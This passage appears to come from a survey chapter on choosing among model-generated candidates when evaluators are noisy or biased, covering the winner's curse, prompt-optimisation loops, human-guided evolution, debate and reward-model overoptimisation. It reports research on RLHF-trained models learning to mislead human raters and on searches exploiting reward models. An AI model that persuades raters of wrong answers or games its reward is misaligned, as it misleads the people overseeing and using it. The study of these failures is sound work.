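Agreement on 68% of answers therefore implies that each evaluator is right 80% of the time, and nobody has to mark the answers to work this out. Weaver solves similar equations for every pair of evaluators. It uses labels for about 1% of the data to estimate how many answers are correct overall, and it drops evaluators that seem too unreliable.

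With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. A small model trained to imitate the combined score kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation spent on evaluation by up to 99.97%.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes the evaluators' errors are independent, given whether an answer is correct. If two evaluators share every mistake, they agree 100% of the time, and the equation above would imply that both are perfect. The assumption does not hold exactly in Weaver's own published data, where the eight judges often accepted the same wrong MATH-500 answers.

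Weaver can still work well when the assumption fails. In Iyengar's comparison, its combined score beat the judges on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA, so a team should test the combination on labelled examples from its own task.

### Planning the budget from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, starts with a small pilot on problems with known answers. It typically draws 8 to 64 samples per problem and records which are correct and which the evaluator accepts. From these, it estimates how p, t and f vary between problems and how much the models' and judges' errors overlap. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each way of using the budget, and picks the best. The options include which model to use, how many candidates to draw, how many judges to ask and where to set the threshold.

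On problems outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting tested. Every fixed rule fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using one judge fell short by only 0.1 points on MATH-500 but by 2.6 on GPQA, while always using nine fell short by 1.7 and 3.8 points respectively.

Some of the comparisons make SPLIT look better than it is. A rule that always used the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, but that test used a simulated evaluator and included budgets too small for even one sample from that model, so the rule submitted nothing at those budgets. With real tests on CodeContests, SPLIT led the same rule by 0.3 points, which could be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the result also depended on the version of SPLIT. One that assumed the same error rates for every issue lost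 2.4 points, while one that let them vary lost 0.3.

SPLIT can choose well even when its predictions are poor, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. On MATH, its worst prediction at each budget was off by 11 points on average, but its choices lost only about half a point. But the pilot has to resemble the later work. When Iyengar used the oldest software agents to predict how many issues a wider pool would solve, small pilots gave estimates that were far too low.

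Instead of modelling the errors, a team could measure the success rate at each value of N and choose the N with the highest rate. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how much data this takes for best-of-N. A standard method needs 192,000 answers to estimate the success rate on 100 questions for every N from 1 to 64, to within about 3 percentage points and with 95% confidence in the whole curve. Their more efficient method needed 79,133 in a test on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

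Most of the gain usually comes early. Across 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve was within about 3 points of its best value by 10 candidates. A small pilot may therefore be enough to find a reasonable budget, but not to show that 40 candidates are better than 20.

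## What does random error in the scores do to selection?

When an evaluator gives a number instead of a yes or no, chance can raise or lower that number. The same program's running time varies slightly from run to run, and two people may give the same essay different grades. A search that picks the top score still tends to find a better candidate than a single random draw would. But the winner's score is usually too high, so the search gains less than the scores suggest.

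### The Gaussian selection model

Suppose every candidate has a true quality that nobody can observe directly, and the evaluator adds a random error to it:

score = true quality + noise

Assume that the two are independent and that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with an average of 0. True quality has a standard deviation of s, and noise has a standard deviation of e. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). Real differences between candidates make up this share of the variance in scores:

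h² = s² / (s² + e²)

In this model, a candidate's expected true quality is h² times its score. If half of the variance in scores is noise, h² is 0.5, and candidates that score 3 have a true quality of 1.5 on average. Fairly good candidates are more common than excellent ones, so a high score comes more often from a fairly good candidate whose score was raised by error than from an excellent one whose score was lowered.

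Now let κ_N be the average value of the highest of N draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The winning score in best-of-N averages κ_N × √(s² + e²), and multiplying this by h² gives the winner's expected true quality:

true gain = κ_N × s² / √(s² + e²)

Animal and plant breeders use the same relation, called the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the average on the measured trait, and R is the improvement in their offspring. If the selected animals exceed the herd's average by 10 units and h² is 0.3, their offspring will exceed that average by about 3 units.

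Drawing more candidates never hurts in this model, but the benefit of each extra candidate shrinks quickly. Even with 1,000 candidates, κ_N is only about 3.24. The result depends on the noise being normal, because an evaluator that occasionally makes huge errors can fill the top scores with bad candidates.

### The winner's curse

The winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

κ_N × e² / √(s² + e²)

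Choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive, so the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high. This is called the *winner's curse*, or the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that it occurs even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each one is right on average when taken alone.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because random error then has less influence on which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their simulated estimates of this effect,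 but its direction did not change.

One remedy is to multiply each score's distance from the average by h². If every candidate has the same amount of noise, this corrects the winner's score but doesn't change which candidate wins. It can change which candidate wins if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose s = 1 and each rating has a noise spread of 2. A candidate that scores 3 on a single rating has an h² of 0.2 and an expected quality of 0.6. A candidate that averages 1 over 16 ratings has an h² of 0.8 and an expected quality of 0.8, so it is the better choice.

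The correction requires an estimate of s, the true spread. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the history of the idea, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the spread from all the options, then pulls each score towards the average accordingly.

### How to spend 64 ratings

Averaging m independent ratings of the same candidate divides the noise variance by m. With a fixed number of ratings, scoring more candidates therefore means scoring each one less accurately. The table shows this tradeoff for 64 ratings when the true spread is 1 and the noise spread is 2.

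| Candidates | Ratings of each | Average winning score | Winner's average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 5.24 | 1.05 | 4.19 |
| 32 | 2 | 3.58 | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.74 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

Rating 16 candidates four times each gives the best result. Rating 64 candidates once each produces by far the highest winning score, but random error accounts for four-fifths of that score. If the scores had no error, the best of 64 would have a true quality of 2.34.

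The best split depends on the noise and on how much of the budget it takes to produce a candidate. If the noise spread is only 0.5, rating 64 candidates once each gives a true gain of 2.10, compared with 1.71 for 16 candidates rated four times each. If the noise spread is 4, the best split is eight candidates with eight ratings each, which gives a gain of 0.82. In the original example, if producing a candidate used as much of the budget as four ratings, the best number of candidates would be only seven or eight.

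A search can rate every candidate once, drop the clearly bad ones and use the remaining ratings on the rest. This takes fewer ratings than rating every candidate repeatedly, but the survivors' first scores are still inflated, because those scores were used to decide which candidates survived. An unbiased estimate of the final winner's quality needs ratings that weren't used to choose it.

### Evolution with noisy scores

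Noise becomes a bigger problem as an evolutionary search progresses, because the candidates usually become more alike while the noise stays the same. With 16 candidates per round and a noise spread of 2, the expected gain is 0.79 when the candidates' true spread is 1, 0.21 when it is 0.5, and 0.05 when it is 0.25. Each halving of the true spread cuts the gain almost to a quarter, whereas without noise it would only halve the gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) compares this kind of stall to the limits on progress that Arnold and Beyer studied in evolution strategies, a family of methods often used to optimise lists of numbers.

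Scoring each candidate several times helps most when the noise is large compared with the differences between candidates. It therefore makes sense to use few ratings early in a run and more later, or to save the extra ratings for candidates near the selection cut-off, because re-rating a clear winner or loser rarely changes which candidates are selected.

Another approach is to keep a larger population and select several parents. A bad candidate that is selected by luck then produces only some of the next generation, and its offspring get fresh scores, which will probably be lower. If the search combines several parents, their errors also partly cancel out. A larger population works well when candidates take few resources to produce and the search has many rounds to correct its mistakes, but it is less useful if the search has to submit its top-scoring candidate soon.

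Re-scoring the current best candidate makes it easier for better candidates to replace it, but also for worse ones. Suppose the noise spread is 2 and the current best has a true quality of 0 but a lucky recorded score of 4. If the search keeps that score, a new candidate with a true quality of 1 has only a 7% chance of winning. If the search re-scores the current best before comparing the two, that chance rises to 64%, but the chance for a candidate with a true quality of −1 also rises, from less than 1% to 36%. If nine in ten new candidates are like the worse one and the rest are like the better one, re-scoring lowers the true quality of the current best on average, while keeping the lucky score leaves it almost unchanged.

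An acceptance threshold deals with this problem directly by requiring a new candidate to win by a minimum margin. Let μ be the average true effect of a change, which is negative if most changes are harmful. With independent noise, the expected true effect of a change with measured gain d is μ + h²(d − μ). This is positive only if

d > −μ × e² / s²

Suppose the average change lowers quality by 1, the true spread s is 1 and the noise spread e is 2. The search should then accept a change only if its measured gain is more than 4. Averaging four ratings lowers this threshold to 1. Hu and Tang show that this rule gives the best expected result for a single decision, provided that s, e and the average change μ are known. Rakshit, Konar and Das, in *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms*, point out that it is hard to identify the better candidates without knowing the noise statistics. Scoring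 the same candidate several times gives an estimate of e, but estimating μ and s requires a trial with much more accurate scores.

These remedies don't always work. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) analysed how long a simple evolutionary algorithm takes to solve a noisy problem, and found that neither re-evaluation nor a threshold made it more tolerant of noise, but a small change to the threshold rule did. This is consistent with the table above, because averaging several scores reduces the noise in a comparison, while replacing one old score with one new score only replaces one random error with another.

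### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on loops in which a language model improves its own instructions. Each loop starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model reads the current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set of items with known answers and adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. Like most such systems, the loop reuses the same selection set in every generation.

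An automatic check marks each answer, so the noise comes mainly from the choice of items. In a set of 16, each item is worth 6.25 percentage points, and an instruction can do well because the items happen to suit it. To measure true quality, Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop never used for selection. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (matching customers' messages to 77 purposes) and GSM8K (math word problems).

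In some runs, every proposed instruction was scored on the held-out items. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average rewrite lowered the score in every setting, by 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 selection items, the true advantage of the highest-scoring of the four versions over their average was only 1–51% of its measured advantage. The Gaussian model predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points. Using the actual distribution of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites, reduced the error to 3 points.

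Adopting a change only if it appears to help adds to the overstatement. Suppose a loop considers only one change, which lowers quality by exactly one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is unbiased, but the loop adopts it only when the error in its favor exceeds one standard deviation. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the change appears, on average, to improve quality by about half a standard deviation.

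Hu and Tang wrote down the main study's design and hypotheses before the first run. They ran each condition eight times, for 20 generations per run, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
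|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77, the average recorded improvement in the 16-item loops was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

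The larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but not reliably on the other tasks, and it took 16 times as many evaluations. Results from two existing prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, show that the extra accuracy is more worthwhile when a smaller set would not let the optimiser try more candidates. GEPA evolves instructions until it has used up its evaluations. With 2,250 evaluations on TREC, it built 91 candidate programs when it used 16 items, but only 9 when it used 256. The true gains were almost the same, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256, because the wider search made up for the less accurate scores. However, the 16-item version reported a gain of 45.0 points. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same pool of instructions with either set, and its true gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

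Newer models have the same problem. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B try to improve an instruction that was already good. Over eight runs with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. Scores in an improvement loop can therefore keep rising after real progress has stopped.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first accepted a change only if a statistical test found a significant improvement. The second chose the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used the Bayesian calculation behind the threshold above, with μ and s estimated from a pilot.

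The pilot-based rule worked well on single decisions with fresh items. With a 16-item set, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted only 8% of changes, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the changes the pilot-based rule adopted were still harmful.

None of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind it on average and the rule that split the selection set finished 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. The statistical test did much worse on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one. In eight runs with the smaller model, it adopted only 2 changes, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance,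 so it blocked most of the good changes along with the bad ones.

Reusing the selection set may explain why greedy acceptance worked so well. Once the loop adopts an instruction with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same items, so it acts as a threshold, as in the example with a recorded score of 4. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In the 16-item loops, the scores overstated the gains from later changes by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in, but the experiment doesn't prove that lock-in is the cause.

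Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new selection set of 64 items in every generation. Over three TREC runs, the loops adopted 33 changes instead of 16 but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This was a small exploratory test, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from. Still, the result fits the earlier calculation. If most proposals are harmful, a fresh comparison gives each one another chance to win by luck.

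A small audit set can correct the reported gain without changing the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 unused items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop normally uses to score candidates. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so an audit of this size can't confirm an ordinary improvement in a single run. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

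These experiments involved only instructions for short, automatically marked tasks. An agent working on long software tasks may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which would make each score noisier.

### A search that tolerated a little noise

Small errors may hardly affect a search. In *LLEMA*, Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve new materials that had to meet several requirements, such as a minimum band gap. The system looks up each material's properties in a database or, if they are missing, predicts them with trained models. To test the effect of noise, the team added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every predicted property and repeated the searches.

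They then checked 150 candidates from the noisy searches with density functional theory, a much slower method based on quantum mechanics. 141 met the requirements, compared with 144 of 150 from the ordinary searches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The noisy and ordinary searches also used mostly the same chemical elements, with an overlap of 84–100% on four tasks. However, the noisy searches produced a lower share of valid candidates overall, so the noise did some harm.

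The Gaussian model would predict this small effect. If the added error is in electronvolts, 0.05 is tiny compared with a required band gap of 2.5. If the true values had a spread of 1 and the noise had a spread of 0.05, best-of-N would lose about 0.1% of its gain. The test is therefore weak evidence about searches with noisier scores. In another test, Abhyankar and colleagues removed the trained models, which left many candidates without scores. The share of candidates that met the requirements fell from over 25% to under 5%, so even imperfect scores were far better than missing ones.

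### Why averaging does not remove bias

Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary optimization in uncertain environments*, distinguish a noisy fitness function from one that only approximates the real goal. The errors of such an approximation are bias. The random errors in the materials experiment tested the effect of noise. The quantum-mechanical check on the ordinary searches tested for bias in the trained models, and 6 of the 150 candidates failed it.

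If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the search is unaffected. Bias does harm when it favours some candidates over others. Suppose it has a spread of b across candidates and is unrelated to their quality. With m ratings per candidate and a noise spread of e per rating, the true gain becomes

κ_N × s² / √(s² + b² + e²/m)

More ratings shrink only the last term. With 16 candidates, a true spread of 1 and no bias, the gain approaches 1.77 as the number of ratings grows. If the bias also has a spread of 1, the gain never exceeds 1.25, no matter how many ratings each candidate gets. Four ratings per candidate would give the same gain in the earlier example, which had a noise spread of 2 and no bias.

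The same error can be noise in one search and bias in another. If Hu and Tang's loops had scored each instruction on many new sets of 16 items, the error from the choice of items would have averaged out. Scoring it again on the same 16 items would have repeated nearly the same error. Similarly, averaging ten grades from one person for the same essay would not remove that person's preferences, but averaging grades from ten people might.

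Oved and colleagues encountered both kinds of error in their transaction-scheduling task. Each evaluation used a randomly drawn workload, so a program could score well by getting an easy one. To remove this luck, they re-evaluated the best program from each run. Re-evaluation did not lower the score of the schedule that left out almost all the work, because that shortcut worked on every workload.

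Evolution makes this difference more important. A program's offspring can inherit a shortcut like this one, but they don't inherit a lucky score, because they get new random errors when the evaluator scores them.

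## How well do human raters steer a search?

No program can reliably measure whether a tune is pleasant or a picture is interesting, but a person can judge either in seconds. Searches that use people as evaluators have evolved attractive music and images from random beginnings, but people are slow and get tired. They also make some mistakes consistently, so a search that tries many candidates can select ones that people overrate.

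### Evolution with a person as the fitness function

*Interactive evolutionary computation* is evolutionary search in which a person replaces the fitness function. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and traced it to the biologist Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" of 1986. Dawkins's program drew branching figures from genes that set the number and angles of the branches. The user chose a figure, and the program mutated that figure's genes to draw more figures. Repeated choices led to shapes that looked like insects.

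The artist Karl Sims evolved equations. Each equation gave the colour of every pixel in a picture, and adding time as a variable turned the picture into a film. His installation Galapagos let visitors to a Tokyo museum evolve their own graphics.

The method has also been used to tune hearing aids. Only the person who wears a hearing aid can tell how well it works, so the wearer guides the search by judging sounds played through different settings. According to Takagi's Japanese edition of the survey (2002), users preferred hearing aids tuned this way to ones tuned by a conventional method that compensates for lost loudness. The tests used speech, speech with background noise, and music.

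In one experiment that Takagi describes, people adjusted three lights on a computer-generated figure to create a particular impression. Interactive evolution, in which the user does the selecting, helped people with little or no design experience. It made no significant difference for experienced designers, who already knew how to get the effect they wanted.

### Fatigue limits the size of the search

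A screen can show only a limited number of pictures at once. Sounds and films are harder to compare because people have to play them one at a time and remember the earlier ones. Takagi says users usually get too tired to continue after 10 or 20 generations.

SBART, a program for evolving pictures, shows 20 images per generation, so a user sees 400 in 20 generations. AlphaEvolve usually scores thousands of programs. With only 400 candidates, a search can't count on finding rare improvements. If one mutation in 1,000 is useful, the chance that the user sees at least one is 33%.

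People's standards also shift during a session, although this may matter less than fatigue. Takagi reports simulations in which the variation measured in real users' judgments had little effect on the search. The target in this kind of work is usually broad. A car designer may be happy with any of several designs that give the right impression, and two images that a user can't tell apart are equally good to them.

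One way to reduce raters' work is to collect judgments more efficiently. GenJam, a system that evolves jazz melodies, lets the listener press a "good" or "bad" button while the music plays, so a single melody yields judgments on several phrases. Another way is to predict some of the user's judgments from earlier ones. In simulated tests of a system based on paired comparisons, this cut the number of evaluations by 40%. But the search then depends partly on a model of the user, which makes its own mistakes.

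### DarwinTunes: music evolved by listeners

A large group can share the work of rating. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) ran a system called DarwinTunes for 2,513 generations with ratings from 6,931 people. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* explains how it worked. The system kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of music. Listeners scored 20 at a time on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". The system then paired up the ten highest-scoring loops and combined their musical elements to make 20 new loops, which replaced the 20 that had been scored.

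Inside Science reports 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops, or about 1.7 ratings per loop, so individual scores must have been noisy. But each batch had ten parents, so one loop selected because of a lucky rating had a limited effect on the next generation.

To check whether the music had improved, the team had people re-rate 2,000 loops chosen at random from the whole run. According to New Atlas, average appeal rose quickly for the first 500–600 generations and then levelled off. The early improvement came partly from more pleasing chords and rhythms.

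Listener fatigue is an obvious explanation for the plateau, but it doesn't seem to be the main one. MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into two parts:

change in average appeal = effect of selection + effect of transmission

Whether the music improves depends on both selection, which is how much better the chosen parents are than the average loop, and transmission, which is how much the offspring differ from their parents. If the parents are 0.3 points better than average but their offspring are 0.3 points worse than the parents, the music stops improving even though the listeners are still choosing well. The analysis attributed most of the plateau to offspring inheriting their parents' qualities less faithfully.

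In a commentary described by the BEACON Center, Chris Adami suggested a reason. Loops with clear chords also tended to have complex rhythms, and mixing two parents probably broke up these successful combinations. More ratings would not have fixed that, but a different way of combining loops might have. In a published reply, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) called for more research on how much cultural change comes from selection and how much from the ways people transform what they pass on.

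### Picbreeder: images that nobody was aiming for

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures. It showed a user 15 images, and the user chose one or more as parents of the next 15 (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*). Users could publish an image, and others could continue evolving it. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images in seven years.

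A small network generates each image by calculating each point's brightness from its position. The networks start out simple, and mutations add new parts. Users found recognisable cars, butterflies and faces this way, including a well-known skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an automatic search could find six of these images again. They used Picbreeder's software but replaced the users with a score for how closely each image matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and let each run last up to 30,000 generations.

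| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

A full automatic run towards the skull generated about 4.5 million candidates, while the people whose choices led to the original skull saw about 1,100, at 15 images per generation. The automatic search failed because the images on the way to a skull don't look like skulls. Its score favoured small changes that increased the resemblance, so the search discarded the crescents and doughnuts that could have led further. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalised those shapes even more.

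Picbreeder's users were good at recognising something interesting when it appeared. Nobody set out to evolve that skull, and the researchers picked it as a target only after someone had found it. Woolley and Stanley say that a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve it again from scratch, and that users who arrived with a specific image in mind often became frustrated. The skull's discovery therefore does not mean that people are better than programs at reaching a chosen target.

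Later automatic methods have also done better on fixed targets. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) used quality-diversity search, which keeps good examples of many different kinds of image, and found that it far outperformed a search that selected only for resemblance to the target. MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve's database borrows from, is a quality-diversity method. It can keep a good image of a doughnut even when the target is a skull.

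*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace Picbreeder's users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. The users' collection was sharper and more varied, scoring 0.681 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 0.614 for the model's standard setup and 0.612 for random choices. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised its score to 0.665, but 10–20% of the resulting images were busy patterns with no recognisable subject. The model also tended to return to its favourites. In one run with a longer memory, all the top-rated images were drink-can lids seen from above, according to *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026). Picbreeder may therefore have benefited from many users with different tastes, as well as from each user's judgment.

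### How often raters agree, and why they compare

Raters' different tastes helped Picbreeder, but they are a problem when a search needs to find the better of two answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the paid raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group of paid raters agreed on about 77%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

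If two raters agree 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 84% of the time, by the same calculation that Weaver uses. This estimate is misleading if the raters disagree because they want different things, since neither is then wrong.

A search guided by a rater with 84% accuracy can still often miss the best answer. Suppose 64 answers compete in a knockout tournament, with one rater deciding each match. The best answer has to win six matches, so if it has an 84% chance in each, it wins the tournament only 35% of the time. The winner will still usually be better than average. Repeated ratings help if the errors are random.

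People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to give each one a score. Comparisons also cancel out differences in how raters use a scale. A score can be written as

score = quality of the answer + rater's leniency + random error

Suppose answer A deserves 3.4 out of 5 and answer B deserves 3.0. A strict rater who takes off a point gives A 2.4, and a generous rater who adds a point gives B 4.0, so the worse answer gets the higher score. If either rater compares both answers, that rater's bias affects both equally, and A wins unless random error reverses the order.

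But a comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is any good, so comparisons alone are enough for best-of-N but not for resampling.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Asking people to compare answers doesn't remove biases that make them prefer the wrong one. Wen and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of, made models more convincing but not more correct at answering questions and writing programs.

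They then trained models on correctness itself, rewarding a model only if its answer was right or its program passed every unit test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this training did not improve the explanations, which were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark the answers as "unsure". Approval can therefore be a poor guide to correctness, since either can improve without the other.

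One could blame the training reward rather than the human evaluators. The experiment partly supports this, because rewarding correctness had fewer side effects. But rewarding correctness isn't a general solution, because human judges are needed in exactly the cases where correctness can't be measured automatically. The evaluators might also have caught more mistakes with more time or expertise.

The same problem can affect a search that doesn't train the model, because drawing more candidates makes an especially persuasive wrong answer more likely to appear and be selected.

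### Picking the best of many models by public vote

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A developer who enters several versions of a model and releases only the one with the highest rating is using a form of best-of-N.

According to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Arena also showed proprietary models to voters more often than open models and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data on what voters liked. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers were fitting their models to Arena rather than improving the models' general quality.

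When several versions are rated, the highest rating will usually be too high because of the winner's curse. New votes after the release would correct this error. They wouldn't help if the version won because it suited Arena voters particularly well, since those voters would keep preferring it even if it was no better at other tasks.

Arena's organisers disputed the study's analysis. They said that all developers were free to submit more models for testing, and that a developer who chose to test more was not treating the others unfairly. Their reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, since the best of ten ratings is inflated even if every developer is allowed to test ten versions.

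Singh and colleagues acknowledged how much work it takes to run the leaderboard. They thought some of the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies, and they sent Arena their recommendations before publishing the study.

In a separate case in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena. The version that voters had tested differed from the one Meta released to the public, so their votes were little evidence of the public version's quality. Arena updated its policies in response.

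*Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how well it performs on long, consequential tasks. The votes are useful to a company that wants people to like its chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model can carry out a month of research correctly.

### Do critiques and debate help people judge?

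A language model can help a rater by pointing out possible flaws in an answer. Checking whether line 40 of a program mishandles an empty list is easier than searching the whole program for bugs. In a *debate*, two people or models argue for different answers and the rater decides between them, so each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Critiques, like a stricter threshold, can help a search even if they lead the rater to reject some correct answers, as long as they cut false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

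In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's critiques of programs with human-written ones. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases. The model sometimes invented bugs. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

Controlled experiments on debate have mostly used questions about a text that the judge can't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people who could read the text argue in front of judges who saw only short quotations from it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time when a single person argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being correct. The judges received arguments in both conditions, so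 the difference came from having an opponent.

Language models can also serve as the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates between models, compared with 60% when they answered without seeing any arguments. Part of that gain came from the information about the text that judges got from the debates, so it is weaker evidence for the value of an opponent than the 10-point difference in the earlier study.

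In both experiments, the debaters could quote evidence from the text that could settle the question. Debaters arguing about whether a research idea is promising would find it much harder to produce decisive evidence, because it may not exist yet. If both debaters share a false belief, neither is likely to point it out.

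## What happens when a search optimises hard against a reward model?

People rate candidates too slowly for a search that needs thousands of scores, so developers often train a reward model to predict human judgments. Picking the candidate with the highest predicted score works well when there are few candidates, but with enough of them, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called *overoptimisation*. Picking the top score can end up worse than a single random draw, whereas resampling against a check with fixed error rates at worst levels off at the check's precision ceiling.

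### How a reward model learns

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a person preferred. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the standard assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

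The answers in these pairs are usually ordinary outputs of the generator, but a search selects extreme ones. Best-of-10,000 typically returns an answer from about the top ten-thousandth of the generator's outputs, as ranked by the reward model. If the training data contained 2,000 answers to the same prompt, there is an 82% chance that none of them was that extreme, in which case the reward model has to extrapolate from more ordinary answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a search will then find answers that are far too long.

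### An early case in mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI saw this happen with the maths word problems of GSM8K. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. For each new problem, a generator with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. This did slightly better than a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once.

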